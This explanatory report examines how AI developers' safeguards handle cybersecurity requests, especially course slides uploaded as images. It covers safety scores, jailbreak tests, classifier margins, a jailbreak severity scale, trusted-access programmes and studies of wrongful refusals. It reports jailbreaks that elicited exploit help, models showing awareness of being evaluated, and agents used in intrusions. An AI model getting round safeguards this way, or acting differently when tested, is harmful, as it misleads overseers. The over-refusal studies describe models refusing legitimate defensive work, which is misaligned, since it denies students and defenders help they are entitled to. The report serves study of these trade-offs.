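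These scores are much better than the independent ones. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 Thinking answered about 1% of the illicit requests unsafely, whereas Ford and colleagues at Appen found an attack success rate of 27% for GPT-5 with image prompts. The Appen study had people write prompts specifically to defeat models and had people judge the answers, while OpenAI used automated graders. Both figures can be right, since a model may refuse nearly all straightforward requests and still answer unsafely fairly often when a skilled attacker writes the prompts.

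The lowest score in the table, 94.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on self-harm, is partly due to grading errors. OpenAI examined the failures by hand and found that the grader had marked some safe answers as unsafe. This check could only raise the score. OpenAI would also have had to check the passing answers to find any unsafe ones that the grader had missed.

### GPT-5.6

By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had dropped the "illicit" and "attack planning" categories from its published image results. It gives no reason alongside the table, but GPT-5.2 Thinking had already scored 100% on both, so the categories may no longer have been useful for comparing models. The remaining categories are hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, which have little to do with hacking slides.

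A month later, OpenAI released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and kept the July versions in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports lower image scores for the August versions in most categories:

| Category | Sol, July | Sol, August | Luna, July | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
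| Extremism | 97.5% | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| Self-harm | 98.9% | 92.3% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| Erotic content | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

Sol's rate of unsafe answers on self-harm was 1.1% in the July results and 7.7% in the August results. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because that setting accounts for most use. Less reasoning could explain part of the difference, but the models had also changed, and the tests or graders may have changed too. The August figures are probably the better guide to how the models answered quick questions in ChatGPT at that time.

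OpenAI's own comparison was between the August models and GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. It found no statistically significant difference for Sol, even though its extremism score was 95.0% and the older model's was 98.2%. This gives a clue to the size of the test, which OpenAI doesn't report with the scores. For two models that each answer n separate prompts, a standard test of the difference is:

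z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, and a difference usually counts as significant when z exceeds 1.96. If OpenAI used that threshold, the extremism test must have had fewer than about 245 prompts. With 200 prompts, the older model would have given about four unsafe answers and Sol about ten. A test of that size can detect a serious failure but can easily miss a doubling of a low failure rate.

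Luna's extremism score fell further, to 93.0%, so it gave unsafe answers nearly four times as often as GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called the drop a minor regression with low statistical significance. The evidence for a decline may be weak, but a real decline of that size wouldn't be minor.

### GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and ran the same kind of image test. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but scored lower on hate content, though the drop was not statistically significant. Both versions of Sol had scored above 98% on hate content, so there was little room for improvement.

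Later that month, OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They performed about as well on images as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a significant improvement on erotic content and no significant declines.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. In late November 2026, the recent updates on its deployment safety page included an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but no GPT-6.2 card. OpenAI may have published one elsewhere or added it later.

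### Separate tests for hacking

OpenAI tests how its models handle cybersecurity requests, but it reports those results separately from the image results. Two tests in the GPT-6 Astra card are relevant to a student's chat. One measures the percentage of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts for which the model refused unsafe help. The other, labelled "Production Chat", gives an average safety score for cybersecurity conversations.

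| Model | Cyber jailbreaks refused | Safety score, cyber chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 95.1% |

OpenAI doesn't say whether either test includes images, so readers can't tell from the results how often Astra would give harmful hacking help in response to a screenshot.

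The table shows how much a score depends on the difficulty of the prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers to at least 97.5% of image inputs in every category of the July test, but it refused only 59% of the cyber jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but a score near 100% on image inputs doesn't suggest that the model would do equally well on images designed to defeat it.

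Astra's lead on the jailbreak prompts partly reflects how OpenAI made the test. OpenAI generated the prompts by having other models attack its earlier GPT models, so the test contains attacks that worked on those models. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, raises this objection and notes that Astra had the advantage of coming last. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model kept out of Astra's training. This makes the improvement more credible, but the prompts were still fixed in advance.

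### Fixed prompts and persistent attackers

A real attacker can read a refusal and try again. OpenAI has a second jailbreak test for this, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance f of succeeding, the chance that the model withstands n attempts is:

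(1 − f)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time has only about a 61% chance of withstanding 50 independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each one may succeed more often than this calculation predicts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, but according to the same commentary, a determined attacker could still jailbreak it and OpenAI is relying on outside monitoring to catch the attempt. OpenAI doesn't describe an adaptive version of its image test.

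### Were the production safeguards on?

The GPT-4V screenshot test included system-level safeguards, since OpenAI credited the 100% rate to the model and its refusal system together. In its 2026 cards, OpenAI states that it runs its main safety benchmarks on the model without those safeguards. It doesn't repeat this for the image tests, but it probably ran them the same way.

If OpenAI's filters were off during the tests, the lower scores in 2026 don't mean that its products became less safe than in 2023, because a classifier might block some of the unsafe answers before they reach the user. The scores also can't show whether the filters receive the words in a screenshot.

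OpenAI tested Astra's cybersecurity safeguards together with the model. Known jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working exploits. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These tests are stronger evidence about the whole system than the image scores are, but OpenAI's account of them doesn't mention images.

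### Ordinary use

OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its main safety benchmarks and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. It estimates the rate in ordinary use by replacing the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations with one from the new model and counting the violations. Using this method, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would break its harassment policy. But it excluded conversations that combined text with other media, so the estimate doesn't cover chats where a student uploaded a slide.

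Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. OpenAI found that on the same set of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for image tests could be higher or lower.

### Comparing one card with another

The same model can have different scores in different system cards. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 94.1% for self-harm with images in OpenAI's December 2025 card and 98.6% in its July 2026 card. OpenAI had promised to fix the grader, and it warns that later cards use more recent versions of older models, so either change may explain the higher score.

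OpenAI says readers generally shouldn't compare scores on its main text benchmarks between different cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The same caution makes sense for image scores. The safest comparison is between models in a single table, since OpenAI at least ran them at about the same time.

Comparing developers is even harder. OpenAI's figures aren't evidence about Claude, Gemini, Grok or Meta's models, and a higher percentage in another company's card could mean only that its prompts were easier. A fair ranking would require testing every model on the same images, including screenshots of hacking requests, and scoring the results the same way. Each model would also have to be tested with and without its production safeguards, since a student using a chat assistant encounters the model and its safeguards together.

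## How do the rules for cybersecurity requests treat course material?

A refusal is a mistake only if the developer meant the model to answer. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has published a list of the cybersecurity work that its safety classifiers should block or allow, so readers can check where course material belongs. Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
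|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, evading antivirus software, denial-of-service attacks | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, password attacks, developing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Education and certifications, patching, analysing logs | Allow |

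Anthropic prohibits cybersecurity activities that help attackers far more than they help defenders. The company acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including ways to evade detection, but it prohibits them because they can do so much harm and often appear in real attacks.

The benign category covers much of what happens in a classroom. It includes education, certifications, questions about historical vulnerabilities, high-level descriptions of attacks, and practices taught in schools or found in textbooks or on Wikipedia. A student who uploads a slide on network scanning and types "summarise this" is making a benign request.

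### One course, four categories

A full course can include topics from all four categories. Anthropic doesn't classify courses by lecture, but most of the usual topics appear in its lists. The table below applies those lists to requests in which a student asks Fable 5 to do the work rather than explain it.

| Course topic | Category if the model does the work |
|---|---|
| Configuring firewalls and installing patches | Benign |
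| Scanning publicly accessible systems | Low-risk dual use |
| Finding flaws that ordinary scanners detect | Low-risk dual use |
| Guessing or stealing passwords | High-risk dual use |
| Gaining higher privileges and moving between machines | High-risk dual use |
| Writing exploits for memory-corruption flaws | High-risk dual use |
| Evading antivirus software | Prohibited |
| Setting up covert channels to control hacked machines | Prohibited |

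A request for a textbook-level explanation of any of these topics should be benign. The task also matters more than the topic in other parts of the list. For example, taking malware apart to understand it is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. Phishing with a malicious attachment is also prohibited. Social engineering that involves no malware or other hacking is outside these classifiers' scope, but a different safeguard may handle it.

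Practical exercises are harder to classify. Students learn penetration testing by attacking practice machines that an instructor has set up, so the exercises are both education and penetration testing. Anthropic doesn't specify which entry in its lists should take priority. The company planned to block high-risk work on Fable 5, even when it was legitimate, until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. A student therefore can't count on getting help by explaining that the target is a practice machine.

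### Why some harmless requests are blocked on purpose

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, a zone it calls the "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The effect is like lowering the threshold on an alarm. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a request is harmful and blocks the request when

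p ≥ t

If the developer lowers the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.1, the classifier begins to block requests with a 20% chance of being harmful. If its estimates are accurate, four out of five of those requests are harmless. The developer accepts these errors to block the one that is harmful.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may get help only with tasks inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then were of this minor kind.

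Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded to their report with export controls on June 12, three days after the model's release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. The company found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

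The requests blocked because of the margin are mostly low-risk. Anthropic doesn't intend to block any benign requests and attributes any such blocks to the margin.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the later Claude Opus 5, reports that the model's cybersecurity checks cover everything it reads, including files and search results, and that any of this material can trigger a block. A slide about hacking might therefore trigger a block even if the student's typed question is harmless.

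When Fable 5 blocks a student's request, the system notifies the student and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. That model has its own safeguards, which Anthropic described in July 2026 as blocking prohibited and high-risk requests by default. The older model may well answer a harmless question caught by the margin, but it will probably also block a request for a working exploit.

### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

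Anthropic relaxed one of the rules in September 2026, when *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that people could use the model to discover software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation or scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model. In the system card, Anthropic describes vulnerability discovery as an exception and says the safeguards are otherwise designed to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before.

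The change helps students most with lectures on reviewing source code. Fable 5.1 can look for the flaw in a sample program, but it still can't help with the next exercise, which asks the class to exploit that flaw.

Anthropic estimated that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Because part of that drop comes from the new rule and part from more precise classifiers, the figure doesn't measure how much better the system had become at recognising harmless requests.

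Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about another 60% in early testing, while Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, and Opus 4.8 still answers those requests instead.

If both reductions applied to the same traffic, the remaining share of blocks would be:

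0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

That would mean 16 blocks on Fable 5.2 for every 100 on Fable 5. This is a rough estimate, because the first figure covers only sessions in Claude Code, while the second also covers the Claude chat app and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. Neither figure separates out students. Still, blocks have clearly become less common, and a student who gave up on Fable 5 in June might have a much easier time with Fable 5.2.

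Anthropic also offers Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable but looser restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's stronger safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

### How serious would a bypass be?

A screenshot that gets a forbidden answer out of a model is a jailbreak, but the answer may be of little use to an attacker. The dispute over the Amazon report showed that developers and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

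Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain (C) measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have.
- Breadth (B) measures how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation (W) measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability (D) measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

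The assessor adds the scores together:

S = C + B + W + D

A higher total gives a higher level. But if C is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the developer can't fix the problem quickly.

Anthropic illustrates the rule on capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

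None of the four scores depends directly on whether the request arrived as text or as an image. Suppose a model refuses to explain port scanning when a student types the question but answers when the student pastes a slide. If the answer contains only information already in the slide or in any textbook, the capability gain for an attacker is zero, and so is the severity. The developer may still want to fix the inconsistency.

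If a screenshot led a model to write expert-quality exploits for many different real systems, capability gain and breadth would both be high. The image format could then raise the total indirectly, because pasting a picture takes no special skill. A method that worked on the first try would score high for ease of weaponisation, and if it were widely known, it would also get the full score for discoverability.

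Many realistic cases lie between these two. A slide might explain a general technique, and the model might adapt it to one particular server. The textbook covers only the technique, so the score would depend on whether public scanners and exploit tools could already do the adaptation. The capability gain is also smaller if only some of the model's suggestions work and it takes an expert to tell which.

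The scale may give too little weight to help for beginners. Its top score for capability gain requires expert-level output or a significant boost to experts. The developers' broader risk frameworks, which set out when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards, focus more on novices. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that their typical test is whether a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could run a whole attack by itself. Amazon's threshold refers to a person with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security, which is roughly what these courses produce.

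The Forum leaves open how to count small amounts of help given to many novices. A jailbreak used to tutor thousands of would-be attackers might do more harm than its capability score suggests. But that concern doesn't apply to a bare summary of a slide, since Amazon's threshold also counts only help beyond what public research and tools provide.

Anthropic benefits from measuring severity against existing tools, because that standard makes the bypass in the Amazon report look minor. But Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is helping to draft the scale. The principle is also reasonable, because a developer that treated every forbidden answer as equally serious would spend as much effort on a port-scanning summary as on a working attack.

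### Why a student's word isn't enough

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code to attempt break-ins at roughly thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns.

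An attacker can easily claim to be a student and upload a slide from a real course to support the claim.

One response is to judge the whole conversation instead of the claim. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it answers, noting any potential harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. Because the model that had the conversation also assesses it, the assessment should still take any screenshots into account. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It would also flag about 1% of harmless conversations.

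The other response is to check who the user is, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes that do so.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which reads the same whether the user wants to repair the code or attack a system that runs it. OpenAI therefore decided to give more capable or permissive tools to people whose identity and purpose it had grounds to trust. Even these users may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

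The first participants were well-established organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists banks such as Citi and security companies such as CrowdStrike, but no universities, among those that had signed up by April.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. In both tiers, the model declines fewer requests for authorised security work, which OpenAI calls "reduced refusals". Some safeguards remain, and approved users still have to turn the setting on. They can test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

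Individuals have to be at least 18 to join and can apply only for Blue. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak doesn't mention students, so it doesn't rule out adult ones. When deciding whether to approve an applicant, OpenAI considers their identity, the intended use, the risk, and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A working defender can meet that last test more easily than someone in the first month of a course.

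Blue would also be of limited use to a student. As of late November 2026, it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but on the newest ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else. Only Red changes the safeguards on those models, and OpenAI limits Red to approved organisations, with a few exceptions.

### Anthropic's verification programme

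Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes a similar split between a Defense Access tier that individuals can join and a Red Team Access tier for organisations only. A third tier, Specialized Access, is for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | Defense Access | Red Team Access |
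|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Typical work | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Can individuals apply? | Yes, from age 18 | No | Yes, on a paid plan | No |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also asks them to describe their security work and aims to decide within two days. The tier is meant for security staff, open-source maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. Students aren't listed, though a student who also does independent research could plausibly apply as a researcher.

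In all three tiers, even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approved users may also have requests blocked by mistake.

Students don't need either programme to get a slide explained, because the ordinary rules treat that as benign. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone can also use the generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but the safeguards may interrupt malware analysis. The Fable 5 list, however, classes malware reverse engineering as benign, so a student on a malware course could be blocked from doing work that Anthropic considers harmless.

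Defense Access doesn't cover penetration testing or exploit development, which students practise in their labs, and individuals can't apply for the tier that does.

A university can apply as an organisation, but Red Team Access would be a poor fit for a class. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users, while the course that Tompkins and colleagues studied had 309 students. The organisation must also attest to background checks and use devices that it controls, and every approved user must belong to the testing team named in the application. A team can support its application by showing that its members hold an offensive-security certification such as OSCP, which students take PEN-200 to earn.

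## How often are legitimate students refused, and do images make it worse?

Most students can't join the programmes for approved users, so they depend on the ordinary safeguards to recognise harmless work. No developer appears to publish how often its safeguards refuse students. The nearest measurement comes from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

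### Refusals at a student competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 typed prompts from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The table combines the results for all three models.

| Kind of prompt | Refusals |
|---|---|
| All prompts | 12.2% |
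| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it more secure, is clearly defensive work. Anthropic classes defensive configuration, malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign on Fable 5, so refusing such work would be a mistake under its 2026 rules. Some prompts were less clearly defensive. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords across a whole network as a training exercise, and Anthropic puts password attacks in the high-risk category for Fable 5.

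Attack vocabulary nearly tripled the refusal rate but can't explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of the 11 terms on the researchers' list, and that these prompts produced about 36 of the 291 refusals.

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They measured the classifiers' performance by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier that used only attack terms and statements of authorisation scored 0.572. Another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt's overall meaning, and scored 0.827. The researchers conclude that models refuse prompts that are close in meaning to harmful ones. The scores show that meaning predicts refusals better than single words do, but the researchers leave open what exactly the models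 have learned to avoid.

Students who said they had permission were refused more often. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement may mark a request as sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make. When they removed the statements from refused prompts and tried again, the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, though the models might have answered some of those prompts on a second attempt anyway. The highest rate in the study was 50.0%, for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation, but it seems to rest on only about ten prompts.

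### How reliable are the competition figures?

The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. One was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might also contain, so the measured refusal rate for malware analysis could be too high.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had labelled 50% of them as refusals, but the researchers labelled only 35%. Campbell and colleagues therefore interpret their published rates as upper limits.

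That doesn't quite follow. The software found refusals in only 12.2% of the full dataset, so a sample in which it found 50% can't have been typical. From the reported 80% agreement, the software must have wrongly counted 35 of its 100 refusals and missed 5 among the other 100 answers. If those error rates hold for the full dataset, the corrected number of refusals is:

(291 × 0.65) + (2,099 × 0.05) ≈ 294

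This is almost the same as the original 291, because the refusals missed in a large group roughly cancel out the false ones counted in a small group. The overall rate of about 12% may be fairly accurate, but the differences between tasks are less certain.

### Newer models

All three models date from 2024. No published study appears to have repeated the test on their successors, and the newer evidence is much more limited.

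When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers every subject and includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how often security students are refused. If one session in a hundred concerned hacking, the safeguards could interrupt all of those sessions and the average could still be below 5%.

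SecurityBrief UK quotes a practitioner who mistakenly described the 5% as a false-positive rate. The practitioner's own tests triggered the safeguards significantly more often, and ordinary defensive terms such as "CVE" (the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw) frequently sent the request to Opus 4.8.

Figures like these can go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test on harmless academic questions, warns that the classifier can change independently of the model.

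Anthropic has since made its blocks less frequent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, interventions fell by 85% for medical and biology questions, and by less for cybersecurity. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that the classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A student who only needs a slide explained may have less trouble with Opus 5, the less capable model.

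### Why a slide could trigger the same mistake

Campbell and colleagues tested only typed prompts, so applying their result to slides is an inference. A lecture slide on exploits may contain most of the attack terms on their list, along with sample commands. A VLM can read those words, and the earlier evidence on refusal neurons suggests that images of harmful text activate much the same refusal mechanism as typed text. If models refuse requests because they are close in meaning to attacks, adding the slide could make a model more likely to refuse a harmless request such as "summarise this".

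A visible course title might have the opposite effect, or it might make matters worse, as the competitors' statements of authorisation did. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Some evidence suggests that incidental words in an image can cause a mistaken refusal. *SAVeS* (Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem, 2026) tested models on household scenes. In one example, a model followed a harmless instruction but refused it after the researchers added a "DANGER" sticker that didn't make the task any more dangerous. Security slides often carry similar warnings, although they are very different images from household scenes.

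### Harmless tasks with alarming images

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) contains the closest test to a student's request. The researchers turned 1,200 harmful written requests into images and asked 18 models only to "Describe the image". They also made a harmless version of each request by replacing the dangerous parts. Hacking was one subject within a broader category of specialised advice.

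The researchers preferred a "safe completion", a response that describes the image without repeating dangerous details and warns the user about the content. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Refusals, harmless text | Refusals, harmful text | Safe completions, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
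| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The models seldom refused images of harmless text, so the harmful words triggered the refusals rather than the mere presence of writing. The developers' choices affected refusals more than model size did. GPT-5 refused hardly any of the images that GPT-4.1 usually refused.

The two right-hand columns overlap. Ren and colleagues scored every human answer as both a refusal and a safe completion, so a careful description with a warning could fall in both columns. Most of GPT-5 Nano's "refusals" were probably useful answers, but nearly all of GPT-4.1's were not.

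A low rate of safe completions is less worrying for course material than the researchers imply. They want models to avoid repeating harmful text because repetition can spread it. But a student who uploads a slide already has the text, and a warning would add little to a summary of port scanning.

Some models also treated the words in the image as the user's request. This error accounted for most of Llama 4 Scout's failures on harmless images. On course slides, it would probably affect exercises. If a slide tells the class to attack a practice machine and a student asks what the exercise is meant to teach, a model could refuse because it treats the exercise as the student's request.

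Ren and colleagues acknowledge that plain rendered text and a single task don't represent real screenshots. They also didn't give the models typed versions of the same material, so we can't tell from their results whether using images made refusals more common.

### Does the image itself add refusals?

The blank-image experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to showing whether an image itself increases refusals, because the typed request stayed the same. Adding a blank image raised refusals of harmless but sensitive questions on three of the four commercial models. The first 100 questions covered only deception and harassment. They then tested 30 questions from each of ten categories and concluded that the first test had understated the increase.

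On a separate set of harmless questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 3% without the image and 36% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 11% to 45%. Telling the three affected models to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of an increase that ranged from 23 to 54, so a developer can't easily fix the problem this way.

Images can make wrongful refusals much more common, but not on every model. The experiment used a blank canvas rather than slides, and a relevant slide might make a model less likely to refuse. The VLSU results show that models still tend to refuse educational questions about alarming pictures when the image matters to the request.

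General instructions to be cautious can make a model refuse more legitimate requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a safety prompt led Qwen3-VL to refuse 40.3% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a benchmark of image questions that only look risky. The same prompt barely affected another model, VisionReasoner.

### Refusing without misreading

Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found that models can decline a question about an image they have processed well enough to answer. A refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model couldn't read a student's slide. They gave three small open models 2,000 ordinary image questions from each of three benchmarks, first with a plain instruction to answer, then with an instruction to abstain if an answer was uncertain, unsupported or not explicitly visible.

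Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question under the plain instruction but declined 32%, 28% and 56% of them on the three benchmarks under the cautious one. LLaVA 1.6 was much less sensitive, declining 3% to 13%. Many of the declined questions were about objects the models had correctly described a moment earlier.

To check whether the models were still using the images, the researchers corrupted each image and measured the change in the model's score for the first word of its original response:

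V = z(original image) − z(corrupted image)

A larger V means that the word depended more on the image. The models' refusals remained sensitive to the image throughout the network's layers, so the models hadn't stopped processing it. This measure is weaker evidence than the earlier correct descriptions, because the first word of a refusal can depend on the image even if the model doesn't have the right answer.

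None of these images was harmful, and the refusals came from an instruction about uncertainty rather than from safety training against hacking. Still, "I can't determine that from the image" is poor evidence that a slide was illegible, so uploading a sharper screenshot may not help.

### Who bears the cost?

A wrongful refusal usually just delays a student, who can look up the answer in a textbook, but the delay can be more serious for someone defending a system under attack. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the requests. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded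 events in hours, work that would usually take days.

The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models. But Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump administration, who argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the blocked analysis is a real example of defenders being denied those capabilities.

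Campbell and colleagues similarly argue that refusals are unfair because they fall mainly on people with good intentions. Attackers can use models without safeguards, while students and company staff often have to use the approved ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) gives this some support. Users can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safety controls, and hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak it.

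The developers argue that some help is dangerous enough to justify many mistaken refusals. Anthropic expected its wide safety margin to frustrate users, but accepted this so that it could make Fable 5's other abilities widely available. On this view, the alternative was no public model at all. The argument is strongest for exploits that freely available models can't write, and weak for slide summaries, because refusing to write one doesn't keep anything from an attacker.

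Zhang and colleagues offer a way to compare the two kinds of error. Their formula gives the number of wrongful refusals that one harmful answer must outweigh before the extra caution is worthwhile:

k = ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (increase in wrongful refusals ÷ reduction in harmful answers)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image added 51 percentage points of wrongful refusals and prevented 18 points of harmful answers. If one sensitive request in a hundred were harmful, k would be 99 × 51 ÷ 18, or about 280. A working attack on a hospital could easily be worse than 280 delayed students, but a harmful answer that repeats a textbook would not be. Nobody outside the companies knows π, and it could differ greatly between a university's users and the general public.

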